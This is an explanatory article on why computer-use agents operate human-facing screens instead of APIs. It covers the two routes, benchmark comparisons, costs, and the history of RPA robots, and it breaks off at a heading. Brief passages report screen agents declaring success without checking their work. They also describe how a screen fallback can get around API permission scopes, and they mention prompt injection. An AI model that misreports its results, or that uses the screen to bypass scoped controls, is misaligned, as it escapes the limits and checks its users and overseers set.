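# Why computer-use agents operate human-facing interfaces rather than structured APIs

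## How an agent uses a screen and how it uses an API

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the interface made for people, reading the screen or the page and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Software often also has an application programming interface (API), a documented set of requests that other programs can send it, with defined inputs and outputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* on the task of putting a one-hour meeting into Google Calendar. With the right credential, an agent creates the meeting in a single API call. An agent working on the screen has to open the calendar, find the day, fill in the fields and press the button.

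Agents that click have become ordinary products, even though an API looks like the obvious choice for a calendar. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched computer use as a public beta in October 2024. It warned that the feature could misread screens and take wrong actions, as Zhu and Cai (2026) recall in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. OpenAI later combined a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal and direct API access in its ChatGPT agent, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. Both companies now offer screen control in their desktop apps.

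An agent can do a task by the screen route, using the interface made for people, or by the API route, sending structured requests. The screen route includes agents that read the page's underlying structure as well as those that read pixels.

### The screen route

An agent uses a screen in a loop. In the version described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, currently 17, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing and zooming in. The model has no direct connection to the machine, so it requests an action, such as a left click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down, and the program carries it out on a desktop, normally a virtual one. The program then returns the result and the model picks the next action, until the model replies in plain text that it has finished.

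Anthropic tells developers that only screenshot and zoom actions have to return an image, and that a short "OK" is enough for any other action. After a click, "OK" means only that the program pressed the mouse button. The model has to take a new screenshot to check whether the pointer was over the right control and whether the application accepted the input. To save time, the model can send a short batch of actions, such as clicking a search box, typing some text and taking a screenshot. The program runs the batch in order and stops at the first error, because the text goes into whatever field the click selected. However, a click that lands just beside the search box may not raise an error.

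An agent's clicks can go wrong because of how screenshots are scaled or captured. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), written for models that newer ones have since replaced, gives the example of a 16-pixel-wide checkbox on a 4K display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is scaled down to 1280 by 720. If the program doesn't convert the model's coordinates back to the full-size screen, every click misses in the same direction. Some dropdown menus belong to the operating system rather than the web page, so a capture of the page leaves them out, and the model appears to mishandle a menu it can't see.

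Many agents therefore read structure as well as pixels. The accessibility tree is a machine-readable list of the controls on a page or in a window, originally made for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users. The documentation for Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree*, a service that captures such trees, lists their contents as the controls' roles, names, values, states and hierarchy. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* has a text equivalent of the screenshot, in which "Getting started" appears as a link labeled ref_2, and the model requests a click on ref_2 instead of guessing at coordinates. The label still works if the layout shifts, and reading the tree often takes fewer resources than processing an image. But the label becomes outdated when the page changes substantially, and the tree describes little of what a page draws as a picture, such as an embedded video or a remote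 desktop, so the model uses coordinates there. Desktop software has similar trees. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* describes watching Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work through them using the Mac's screen-reader interfaces, which return masses of deeply nested text because they weren't designed for automation.

The newest variant replaces single clicks with small programs. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that developers let the model write a script that moves the mouse or fills in the page, so that one step can contain several actions, a loop or a condition. This is still the screen route, because the script presses the same buttons a person would. The result must still be checked afterwards. One of OpenAI's sample programs has the model fill in a visitor badge, and reports success only after separate code has read the words "Badge ready: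 Mira" off the page.

### The API route

An agent that uses an API never sees a page. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developer lists the available functions in the model's prompt, with the name, purpose and parameters of each. The model chooses a function and fills in the parameters. Each parameter has a declared type. For example, a quantity must be a number, and a country must come from a fixed list. The service can then authenticate the caller, check the arguments against the declared types, record the request and return a structured reply. Zhu and Cai call APIs the most legible interface an agent can have because of this sequence. When something is wrong, the reply includes an error code. On the web, 401 means that the server does not accept the credential, and 404 means that it cannot find the thing requested. These codes do not depend on how a page displays errors.

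Every service describes its functions in its own way, so each one used to need its own integration. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and which is now an open standard, gives services a common way to describe their functions so that AI agents can call them. Zhu and Cai report that its July 2026 revision made the core stateless, which means the server no longer has to remember earlier requests, and that a tool that needs continuity gives the model a reference to pass back later. Anthropic's products offer the API route to ordinary users as "connectors", and OpenAI's offer it as "apps" or "plugins". These are ready-made links to services such as Slack or Google Drive. Command-line tools, which take written commands with defined options, also belong to the API route.

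An API checks the form of a request but has no access to what the user intended, so a well-formed call can still be the wrong action. Zhu and Cai point out that valid arguments can mean the wrong thing, that repeating a request can repeat its effect, and that a series of individually allowed calls can add up to something nobody would have allowed.

### Changing a delivery address by both routes

Suppose Ines, a customer of an online shop, has moved and asks an agent to have order 58213 sent to her new address.

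On the screen route, the agent works in a browser where Ines has already signed in. When she signed in, the shop's server gave the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. This created a session, a logged-in state that lets the browser act as Ines until she logs out or the session expires. The agent takes a screenshot, clicks "Your orders", finds the right one, clicks "Change address", replaces the old street, town and postcode, and clicks "Save". The browser then sends the server a form with the new address, along with the session cookie. The server returns another web page, which may show "Address updated" at the top, an error message under the postcode field, or a box proposing a different spelling of the street. The agent has to work out which.

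On the API route the agent sends one request:

```
PATCH /v1/orders/58213/delivery-address
Authorization: Bearer [token issued to "MoveHelper" for Ines]

{"street": "14 Mill Lane", "city": "Leeds",
 "postcode": "LS1 4AB", "country": "GB"}
```

The credential here is a scoped token, which can be revoked and allows a named program, MoveHelper, to take only the listed actions. If the request succeeds, the server returns code 200 and the address now on the order. If the parcel has already left the warehouse, the server might return code 409 with the reason "already_shipped". If Ines allowed MoveHelper to read her orders but not change them, the server refuses the request with code 403.

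The two routes end in the same row of the shop's database. They leave different traces in its log, which might read like this:

```
14:02:11  account=ines  session=7f3c  browser=Chrome
          POST /orders/58213/address  200

14:02:11  account=ines  client=MoveHelper  scope=address:write
          PATCH /v1/orders/58213/delivery-address  200
```

Nothing in the first entry, from the screen route, distinguishes the agent from Ines. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for screen control in Codex, warns users that sites may treat clicks, form submissions and signed-in actions as coming from the user's own account. The shop may have other clues, such as the network address. Anthropic's browser tool runs the browser on the developer's own systems, so, as Anthropic notes, a site sees the developer's network identity. An address in a data centre would look odd for a customer in Leeds and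 would help the shop guess who was clicking, but that clue disappears if the agent works in the browser on Ines's own laptop. A shop could keep a poor log of its API calls, or ask agents to identify themselves on its web pages, but only the token, not the cookie, puts the program's name in the request from the start.

If the agent copies Ines's previous address from an old email, both routes will accept it.

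### Why an agent ends up on the screen

The most common explanation is that no API exists, or that the one that exists lacks the needed function. An agent using an API can do only what the service's developers chose to expose, so if they published a way to read orders but none to change an address, the agent can't change the address. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the command-line version of its coding agent Claude Code, lists design tools, hardware control panels and proprietary apps among the programs that an agent can reach only through the screen. Internal company dashboards are another common example. Some tasks are about the screen itself, so an API would not help. For example, a developer who wants to know why a settings window cuts off its last line on a small display needs an agent that can see the window.

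Other owners could offer an API but choose not to for commercial reasons, or they offer one with limits or charges that keep most agents out. Zhang and colleagues mention in passing that mobile developers often restrict outside API access to keep control of their ecosystems. A shop, for example, earns money from what it shows customers on the way to the checkout, and a program that changes an order in one API request skips all of it. Owners still have to keep the screen open for customers, so an agent that can use the screen can get access without an API.

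The legal reason is that API access normally requires a contract with the owner. The agent's developer registers, accepts terms and receives a key that the owner can withdraw. Ines became entitled to use the shop's pages when she opened her account, and an agent in her browser works under that entitlement even though its developer has no agreement with the shop. How far the entitlement extends is disputed, and it is far from obvious whether the user's authorization should be enough without the owner's. Many sites forbid automated use in their terms, and in the United States the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the law against accessing computers without authorization, gives owners another ground for objecting.

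Technical and commercial reasons for avoiding an API overlap in practice. An owner who wants to charge for access does so through the contract, so a developer who avoids the contract also avoids the bill, and may describe the decision as a technical necessity. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask whether the agent would return to the API once somebody built a missing function, which makes the reason technical, or whether the function already exists and the price or policy would have to change, which makes it commercial.

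### Reliability, auditability and permission control

Reliability is the share of attempts that end in the state the user wanted, and it has to hold over repeated attempts. Zhu and Cai show that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* and its errors are independent, its chance of *k* successes in a row is *p* to the power *k*. An agent that succeeds at 95 percent of tasks has only a little better than a one-in-three chance of finishing twenty without a failure. Zhang and colleagues describe the same compounding within a single task on the screen, where each click is another opportunity for error. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success, a ten-step task has about a 90 percent chance. The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and correct their errors, so measured results matter more.

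Auditability is the ability to reconstruct who did what. Researchers seem to disagree about which route is better for this because they have different observers in mind. Zhang and colleagues rate screen agents as more transparent because the user can watch every click, while API calls happen out of sight. Zhu and Cai count it as an advantage of the API that the service can record the request. Someone watching the agent work learns more from the screen, but someone using the shop's log to settle a complaint three weeks later learns more from the API. Employers are in the second position, and for business customers, OpenAI logs every call that ChatGPT makes to a connected app, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*. On the screen route, the agent's history of screenshots and actions can fill part of the gap if somebody keeps it and the other side trusts it.

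Permission control is the ability to limit what the agent may do. With an API, the service can permit specific functions and refuse all others, whatever the agent attempts. With a screen, the natural unit of permission is a whole application or site. Anthropic's desktop app prompts the user for approval before Claude enters each application and blocks some, such as trading platforms, by default. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, however, there is no sandbox between Claude and the applications, and clicking a link in an email program can open a browser that the user never approved. In Claude Code, the approval prompt for Finder, the Mac's file manager, includes a warning that approval lets the agent read or write any file.

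Logged-in sessions broaden an agent's access further. The browser inside Anthropic's desktop app can import cookies from the user's ordinary browser, site by site, and it remembers logins. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* warns that anything the user signs in to there stays available to Claude in later tasks on that computer. Developers can build finer limits of their own, as OpenAI did in the badge example, where the program rejects any name except Mira. Such a limit is on the agent's side, so the shop cannot see it or rely on it. The limit also has to hold under prompt injection, where the agent mistakes text placed in content it reads for instructions from its user.

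### What the developers themselves prefer

Anthropic says that in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, Claude first uses a connector if one exists, then a browser, and only then the mouse and keyboard on the whole screen. It chose this order for speed and accuracy. By its account, fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them by clicking around in Slack takes much longer and goes wrong more often, though it gives no failure rates. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), which announced the feature in March, already put connectors first. Claude Code tries an MCP server first, then a shell command, then the Chrome browser, and finally screen control, which Anthropic calls the "broadest and slowest" option.

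OpenAI agrees about the top of the list but is less strict about the rest. In its Codex documentation, it advises users to prefer a dedicated plugin or MCP server for getting data and for operations they will repeat, and to choose computer use when the agent has to see the application, as with layout bugs or settings menus. Below that level, the choice depends on the task. Codex is meant to use Chrome for sites where the user has logged in, and a separate built-in browser for pages under development on the user's own machine. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users can choose for themselves, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists Computer, Browser and Chrome without ranking them. All three install as "plugins", so that word alone does not show which route the agent is taking. The built-in browser can also call functions that a website provides, and OpenAI's *Using site tools in the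 ChatGPT desktop app* says ordinary browsing may still work when a site provides none.

In *Three ways Codex can use a computer*, jxnlco (2026) describes keeping a file of standing instructions for Codex. Codex is to prefer a plugin whenever one can finish the task, use Chrome for signed-in sites and screen control for native apps, and ask before it sends, buys or submits anything.

The companies that sell screen control advise treating it as the fallback, as Zhu and Cai also recommend on general grounds. Zhu and Cai add a condition that is hard to meet: the same rules and record-keeping should apply whether the agent uses the API or the screen. Otherwise, the fallback becomes a way around the controls. For example, Ines's token lets MoveHelper change an address and nothing else. If the shop's API is down and the agent carries on in her signed-in browser, it can also cancel the order, read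 her past purchases or change her password. Anthropic's browser does ask for permission before Claude acts on a site for the first time, but that permission covers the whole site rather than the one function Ines originally allowed.

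## The same tasks done through screens and through APIs

A fair comparison gives agents the same goal, starting state and final check, and changes only how they act. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI vs. CLI* that screen agents and programmatic agents have mostly been tested on different applications and tasks, with different checks, so a difference in scores may have nothing to do with how the agents act.

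The comparisons that come closest to this standard date from October 2024 to November 2026. In the earliest, agents succeeded twice as often through APIs as through screens. In the latest, they succeeded about equally often through both. Models improved a great deal in those two years, but much of the difference in results comes from how many of the needed functions each test's API contained.

### Browsing and API calls on WebArena

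*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three agents on WebArena, a set of practice websites that includes a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab, a map, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a clone of the discussion site Reddit. Depending on the task, a program checks for the right answer, the right change to the site or the right final page. With the models of 2024, an agent that browsed the sites by reading each page's accessibility tree completed 14.8 percent of the tasks. An agent that called the sites' APIs from short Python programs completed 29.2 percent, and one that could choose between code and the browser at every step completed 38.9 percent.

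One task was to count the commits, or saved changes, that the user SaptakS had made to a project on the GitLab copy. The browsing agent logged in, opened the project, found the list of commits and began to scroll. SaptakS's commits were far down the page, below many by other people. After 15 steps, the maximum allowed, the agent had found none of them and answered zero, with nothing to show that the answer was wrong. The API agent used three lines of code to fetch the list as structured data and count the matching entries.

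The API agent's success depended on what each site's API offered. GitLab's had 988 endpoints, each accepting one kind of request. The Reddit clone's had 31 endpoints, no documentation and no way to search posts, and the agent did worse there than on GitLab. But the number of endpoints is only a rough guide to how much an API can do. The map's API handled most of the map tasks with 53 endpoints, while the shop's had 556 but no way to add an item to a wish list.

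The researchers also had to prepare the APIs by hand. They used the official documentation where it existed, and elsewhere took the functions from the site's own code and had the model GPT-4o write the documentation. For one of the five sites they had to create new endpoints. An outside developer can't add endpoints to a live website, so the API agent would probably have scored below 29.2 percent with only what the sites had published. The mixed agent did best because it could fall back on the browser wherever a function was missing. Song and colleagues mention Amazon as a real site with no API for shopping, where an agent has to browse.

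### Four ways into the same shops

Online shops should suit an API because product names, prices and specifications fit easily into structured records. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents on 91 tasks in four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers drawn from real web data. The tasks included finding every offer for a particular processor, finding the cheapest suitable console, and completing a checkout.

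The researchers built a separate agent for each way of accessing the shops. The HTML agent used the ordinary web pages. The MCP agent called functions for searching, filling the cart and paying, which each shop defined in its own format. The NLWeb agent sent each shop a question in everyday language, such as a request for laptops below a certain price. NLWeb is an interface built on top of MCP, and all four shops answered through it in the same standard vocabulary for describing products. The retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) agent searched an index of text already collected from the shops' pages instead of visiting the pages, and it placed orders through ready-made functions.

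Each agent ran on four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. These are the averages:

| Interface | Exactly completed | F1 | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML pages | 57% | 0.67 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG index | 68% | 0.77 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | $0.10 | 53 s |

F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision, the share of the agent's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the agent found:

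F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five correct offers and the agent returns four of them plus one wrong one, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. The task still counts as a failure in the "exactly completed" column.

By that stricter measure, the MCP agent was only five points ahead of the HTML agent. It had a much larger advantage in speed and cost, finishing in about a fifth of the time at half the cost. The API's design also affected cost. MCP cost 2.7 times as much per task as NLWeb, a larger ratio than that between HTML and MCP.

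The API agents' lead came mostly from well-defined tasks. When the request named a specific product, MCP had an F1 of 0.90 and HTML 0.77. For carts and checkouts, the scores were 0.92 and 0.77. But for vague requests, such as a compact keyboard suited to working remotely with a laptop, NLWeb scored 0.66, HTML 0.63 and MCP 0.59. Steiner and colleagues observe that an agent with a vague request often has to see what a shop stocks before it can narrow the search, and that weaker models were bad at rewriting queries. GPT-4.1 got only 11 percent of the vague tasks exactly right through MCP. Browsing may help because a results page shows the agent neighbouring products. But there were only 19 vague tasks, so HTML's four-point lead over MCP is weak evidence of this.

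The HTML agent read accessibility trees without screenshots, which the researchers had turned off because adding them to the tree had lowered scores in earlier tests. The experiment therefore didn't measure how well an agent that works from images would have done. The MCP and NLWeb functions also searched by meaning, so a query could match a product described in other words, while the HTML agent used each shop's ordinary search box. Some of the API's advantage therefore came from better search. The difference in search matters less for the checkout tasks, some of which started from a given product page.

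### Desktop tasks with matched checks

Zhou and colleagues compared screen agents with API agents on desktop software in 2026, and the best screen agent outperformed the API agents. The comparison used 440 tasks in 18 applications, including the audio editor Audacity, the LibreOffice suite, the design program FreeCAD and the Chrome browser. The researchers rewrote the instructions to describe the outcome but not the procedure, and removed tasks that made sense only through a screen or only through an API. The same program checked the final state for both kinds of agent, and a task passed only if every check passed.

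The screen agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts. The command-line agents worked through CLI-Anything, a project that provides written commands for operating desktop applications. Each application's set of commands and instructions is called a skill. These agents could read files to check their work, but they were not allowed to edit files directly, which would have bypassed the application.

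The best screen agent, running on GPT-5.4, passed 59.1 percent of the tasks. The best command-line agent passed 48.2 percent, although it ran on the newer GPT-5.5. For the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested by both routes, the gap was much wider:

| Model | Passed by screen | Passed by command line | Time by screen | Time by command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
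| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

Pass rates varied widely between kinds of work. The best screen agent's pass rate ranged from 42.9 percent on note-taking and reference software to 88.2 percent on web tasks. The best command-line agent's ranged from 9.8 percent on graphics debugging to 100 percent on tasks in a game editor. It also did better than the screen agent on computer-aided design, documents and diagrams. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. The command-line agents created the pages and shapes directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram undrawn. On another task, adding four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, every screen agent succeeded by following the program's menus. Every command-line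 agent failed because its commands did not reliably create the labels in the saved project.

Zhou and colleagues then examined 80 failed attempts by the best agent on each route. On the command line, 93.8 percent of the failures came from the skills, which either lacked a needed function or did not work as documented. In 61.3 percent of the screen failures, the agent did not carry out the procedure correctly, for example by doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too early. In the other 38.7 percent, it couldn't navigate to the right control. The researchers acknowledge that these two categories overlap, because an agent that doesn't know the procedure also doesn't know which menu to look for. Some screen agents saw a plausible result and declared success without checking that the file had been saved.

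Most of the command-line failures, then, came from gaps in the tools. To measure the effect of these gaps, the researchers compared the skills with the program that checked the tasks. The original skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6 percent of the program's individual checks. The researchers had GPT-5.5 repair the skills until they could satisfy every check, then reran the command-line agent. Its pass rate rose from 48.2 to 69.3 percent, about ten points above the best screen agent.

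Zhou and colleagues call the 69.3 percent an upper bound because GPT-5.5 read the checking code before making the repairs, added whatever that code required and tested the new functions against the same checks. Developers who write an API for real customers don't know in advance which functions the next task will need, so the same amount of repair work would probably achieve less on new tasks. The figure is not a limit on command-line agents in general, since a better model could score higher with the same skills. Even though the repairs made it possible to pass every check, the agent failed almost a third of the tasks, because it still had to choose the right commands and combine them correctly. Its scores on documents and spreadsheets fell after the repairs, and its score on web tasks stayed at 35.3 percent.

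A similar experiment with the screen agent had a much smaller effect. For 176 tasks, the researchers told the agent exactly which menus to open and which dialogs to confirm. Its pass rate went from 59.7 to 60.2 percent, but its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. The agent no longer had to search for the right menus, but it still had to locate each control on the screen and keep track of a long sequence of steps.

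The rules that kept this comparison controlled also made the agents less capable than those in ordinary use, which can combine screenshots, scripts and direct file edits. The command-line tools were also wrappers, and a software maker's own API might cover more. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test built on professional engineering software, also scores screen and command-line agents by the files they produce. It uses only the command line for its most open-ended tasks, because an agent can use it to install new programs and automate a graphical interface.

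### When both routes offer the same functions

If missing functions explain most of the command-line failures, the next test is to give both routes the same functions. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) made this comparison in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, which mainly studies whether an agent trained on ordinary software can handle embodied tasks, in which an agent perceives a physical environment and acts in it. For each of four research competitions, they built a program with a screen view and buttons for every operation, and had Google's Gemini Flash models operate it with a mouse and keyboard. To see whether the screen was a handicap, they also offered the same operations through a text API, keeping the model and inputs the same.

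| Task | Screen | API |
|---|---|---|
| Walking through a 3D scene to a described place | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Finding a destination by asking a guide for directions | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Marking the part of a 3D scan to handle, such as a drawer handle | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Outlining described objects in a video | 94.6 | 95.8 |

Each row uses its competition's own scoring, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. The largest difference was four points, and scores were higher through the screen in two of the four rows. The tests used a subset of each competition's validation tasks, so gaps of one or two points may well be chance.

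The result suggests that a current model does nearly as well by looking at a screen and clicking as by calling an API when the buttons and the API do the same things. However, Aggarwal and Welleck designed these screens for an agent to use. An old accounting program with nested menus and unlabelled icons would be a harder test.

Aggarwal and Welleck cite ApprenticeBench, which the company NeoCognition made and ran, as evidence from office software. They say the strongest agents did as well through the screen as through APIs, or better, but don't repeat the figures. 网易's *Fable 5.1超越人类却贵了2.5倍，NeoCognition给Agent进公司算了笔账* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, describes the test. The agent joins a simulated construction company as an accounts clerk. It receives a staff handbook, software tutorials and six months of old bills, then processes 100 new bills in the business program Odoo.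 A supervisor comments on each bill during the first month, and after that only at the end of the month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a pass rate of 72 percent on the bills, compared with 68 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 51 percent for the best human tester.

Aggarwal and Welleck also report that, in their earlier work, the gap between screen-only agents and agents with API help had been shrinking with each generation of Claude models. This is better evidence of a trend than comparing the 2024, 2025 and 2026 experiments, which used different tasks as well as different models.

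### How errors compound, and how agents recover

A screen agent needs many more actions than an API agent for the same task, and by the formula Zhu and Cai use, that should put it far behind. Suppose a task takes 50 clicks and keystrokes on the screen or three API calls, and every action has a 99 percent chance of being right:

- 50 screen actions: 0.99^50 = 60.5 percent
- three API calls: 0.99^3 = 97.0 percent

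The calculation overstates the API's advantage, because a call involves more decisions than a click. The agent has to pick the right function, perhaps out of several hundred, and fill in every parameter correctly. If each call had only an 84.6 percent chance of being right, three calls would be no more likely to succeed than the 50 clicks. If the API lacks one of the three functions, the agent cannot complete the task, as happened to the command-line agents in Audacity.

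It also underestimates screen agents, because an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and open another. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one action in a thousand leaves a mistake unrepaired, and the chance of finishing 50 actions rises to 0.999^50, or 95.1 percent. If it repairs only half, the chance is 77.8 percent. An agent can therefore become much better at long tasks by noticing more of its mistakes, even if its clicks are no more accurate. This may be one reason screen agents caught up so quickly.

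A simple repair rate leaves out some limits on recovery. To recover, an agent has to notice its mistake and have enough steps left to fix it. The agents that never checked for a saved file didn't notice theirs. Some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone. Mistakes also tend to come in groups. An agent that has misunderstood which supplier a bill belongs to will fill in every field on the form for the wrong supplier, and trying again won't help.

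API agents also recover from errors, often with better information, because an error code that identifies a missing field is easier to act on than a page that looks slightly wrong. They still have to check the results of calls that return no error.

### Scores on OSWorld-Verified and on harder work

OSWorld is the best-known test of desktop screen agents. Its 369 tasks cover nine applications, including a browser, an email program, an image editor and the LibreOffice suite, according to *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of where agents' time goes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on August 7, lists Claude Fable 5 as the best screen-only model on the revised version of the test, with 86.0 percent. In July 2025, the best single screen-only model on the same list had scored 43.9 percent, and the best screen-only agent framework, which wraps a model in additional software,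 had scored 56.0 percent. Human testers complete about 72 percent of the tasks, according to 赵's *Agent经济学拐点*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

The highest score was 90.2 percent, by an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that could also write code. This fits Song and colleagues' 2024 finding that the agent free to use both routes did best, although the test does not compare the routes directly because the agents differ in many other ways.

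OSWorld-Verified may not be able to measure much more progress. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a research group's review of the test, found serious errors in about 10 percent of the tasks, such as wrong answer keys or instructions too ambiguous to follow. If that share still holds, an agent scoring 90 percent may already be close to the highest meaningful score. Some of the tasks also need no screen. According to a reader's comment on the review, an agent can solve 15 percent of the tasks from a terminal alone.

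An 86 percent success rate is also less impressive in an office than on a leaderboard. If a routine consists of five such tasks and failures are independent, the agent completes all five 47 percent of the time, and someone has to find and finish the routines that failed.

Agents have more room to improve on newer tests. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that Simular's agent Sai reached 73 percent on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, in August 2026, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57 percent. Models that score similarly on other tests can differ widely on ApprenticeBench. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4 percent on OSWorld-Verified, just behind Fable 5, but passed only 36 percent of the construction company's bills in ApprenticeBench, half as many as Fable 5.1, a slightly newer model than Fable 5.

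OSWorld tasks specify what to do, whereas much of the difficulty in ApprenticeBench is in working out the company's unwritten rules, such as which cost code applies when two expenses have the same description but different purposes. The agent would not learn these rules from an API. The bills also involve expired insurance, wrong units and jobs that a predecessor failed to hand over, and NeoCognition deliberately included more difficult cases than occur in an ordinary month. As models get better at operating software, a growing share of their failures will probably come from not working out unwritten rules, and the choice between screens and APIs does little to prevent those failures.

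### Time and cost per task

The evidence on speed and price favours the API much more consistently. In the shops, the HTML agent took 4.7 times as long as the MCP agent and cost almost twice as much. On the desktop, the best screen agent averaged 456 seconds per task, while the best command-line agent averaged 188, or 163 with repaired skills.

These averages include failed attempts, so dividing them by the share of tasks completed gives the time and cost per success. The HTML agent spent about 510 seconds and $0.91 for every shopping task it got exactly right, and the MCP agent spent 100 seconds and $0.44. On the desktop, the screen agent needed about 770 seconds for each success and the command-line agent 390, even though the screen agent succeeded more often.

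Most of the difference comes from the screen agent's loop, in which the agent waits for the model again with every action or short batch of actions. *UI-CUBE* (2025) also cites the OSWorld-Human study's finding that agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people do for the same tasks. Better models aren't necessarily faster. When Steiner and colleagues asked for specific products, switching the HTML agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 raised its F1 from 0.74 to 0.83, but it also raised the time per task from 92 to 624 seconds because the stronger model did more work on each task.

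The size of the gap depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the desktop tasks took only 18 percent longer by screen than by command line. Aggarwal and Welleck found the two routes equally successful but published no timings for that comparison, and say only that efficiency may differ. So there is good evidence that screen agents have closed most of the gap in success where the two routes offer the same functions, but no comparable evidence for time or money.

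Whether this matters depends on what the agent would replace. 赵 reports estimates by Fabrizio Serafini, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, that running a computer-use agent costs about $6 to $8 an hour, against about $10 for an outsourced worker in India. The agent's cost can range from $3 to $15 an hour, depending partly on how often it takes screenshots and how much of the work it can hand to fixed code. An investor in AI companies has an interest in such estimates, and an agent and a person may not produce the same work in an hour. Still, a slow agent on the screen may be cheap enough for a company that now pays people to type data from one program into another.

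These running costs don't include building the API connection. Song and colleagues had to write endpoints and documentation, and Zhou and colleagues had to repair skills for 18 applications, before their API and command-line agents could perform at their best. A screen agent could have started without that work. Suppose a connector costs $5,000 to build and saves $0.25 per task, the difference between HTML and MCP in the simulated shops. It would pay for itself after 20,000 tasks. A large retailer's suppliers might reach that number in a week. A small firm that changes 30 delivery addresses a month would need more than 50 years, so its agent will keep using the screen unless somebody else builds the connector.

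## Office software robots: two decades of automating the screen

Companies had to choose between building a connector and working through the screen long before AI agents existed. In the early 2000s, firms such as Blue Prism in Britain began selling software that logs in to office programs and follows fixed scripts to type, click and copy as a clerk would. The industry later named this robotic process automation (RPA). Van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl explain in *Robotic Process Automation* (2018) that RPA works from the outside in, operating the user interface of other systems without changing the systems themselves.

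Like a computer-use agent, an RPA robot operates software through the screen. But a person writes the robot's steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses each step as it works.

### How a software robot works

Early tools recorded a user's actions and replayed them exactly. A replay failed if anybody touched the screen while it ran, as Neil Wright of Blue Prism recalls in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015). Developers can still start from a recording, but a modern robot finds each control by a selector, a description such as "the text field named Postcode in the window titled Customer accounts". The selector still works if the window moves. If the robot receives only a picture of the program, as on a remote desktop, it has to match images or read text from the picture.

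Suppose the shop where Ines ordered keeps its customer accounts in a program from the 1990s that has no API. Every evening, a robot copies the day's address changes into it. A simplified version of its script might read:

```
log in with the password stored for "robot-07"
for each row in the queue "address changes":
    type the row's account number into field "Account"
    click button "Find"
    wait up to 10 seconds for field "Postcode"
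    type the row's postcode into field "Postcode"
    click button "Save"
    wait up to 10 seconds for text "Saved"
    if anything is missing: save a screenshot,
        mark the row "failed", go on to the next
```

The robot gets its password from an encrypted credential store when it logs in, so nobody has to write the password into the script. A central scheduler sets when and on which machine each robot runs, and divides the rows if several robots share a queue. A run log records the steps, and an employee deals with the failed rows in the morning. This robot is "unattended", meaning it runs on a server with nobody watching. An "attended" robot runs on an employee's own computer when the employee starts it.

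### Why companies automated the screen

Many old office programs have no API because their makers expected only people to use them. The business rules may sit in the same code as the screens, and few people may still understand that code. Adding an API would mean changing a program that the company needs to keep running. Chris Lamberton of the consultancy EY told UiPath, a large RPA vendor, that money to replace legacy systems is hard to find, so EY used robots to "wrap around" them.

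Sometimes the program belongs to another organisation. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, 2026) automated the collection of mammography and breast ultrasound reports for a doctor in Brazil. The reports were on a laboratory's web portal, which had no link to the doctor's records platform and no button for downloading reports as PDFs. The doctor had been looking up each patient and saving each report by hand.

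Even where a company could connect its systems properly, the work had to wait for the IT department. A task that occupies four clerks may never reach the top of that department's list, but may still be well worth automating for the manager who pays them. EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016) describes IT departments as constantly stretched and recommends that business units run the robots themselves. It advertises savings of 25 to 40 percent or more on manual work in less than a year, without any change to existing systems. EY was selling RPA projects, so these figures are best read as a sales pitch, but they show what attracted customers.

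### Telefónica O2

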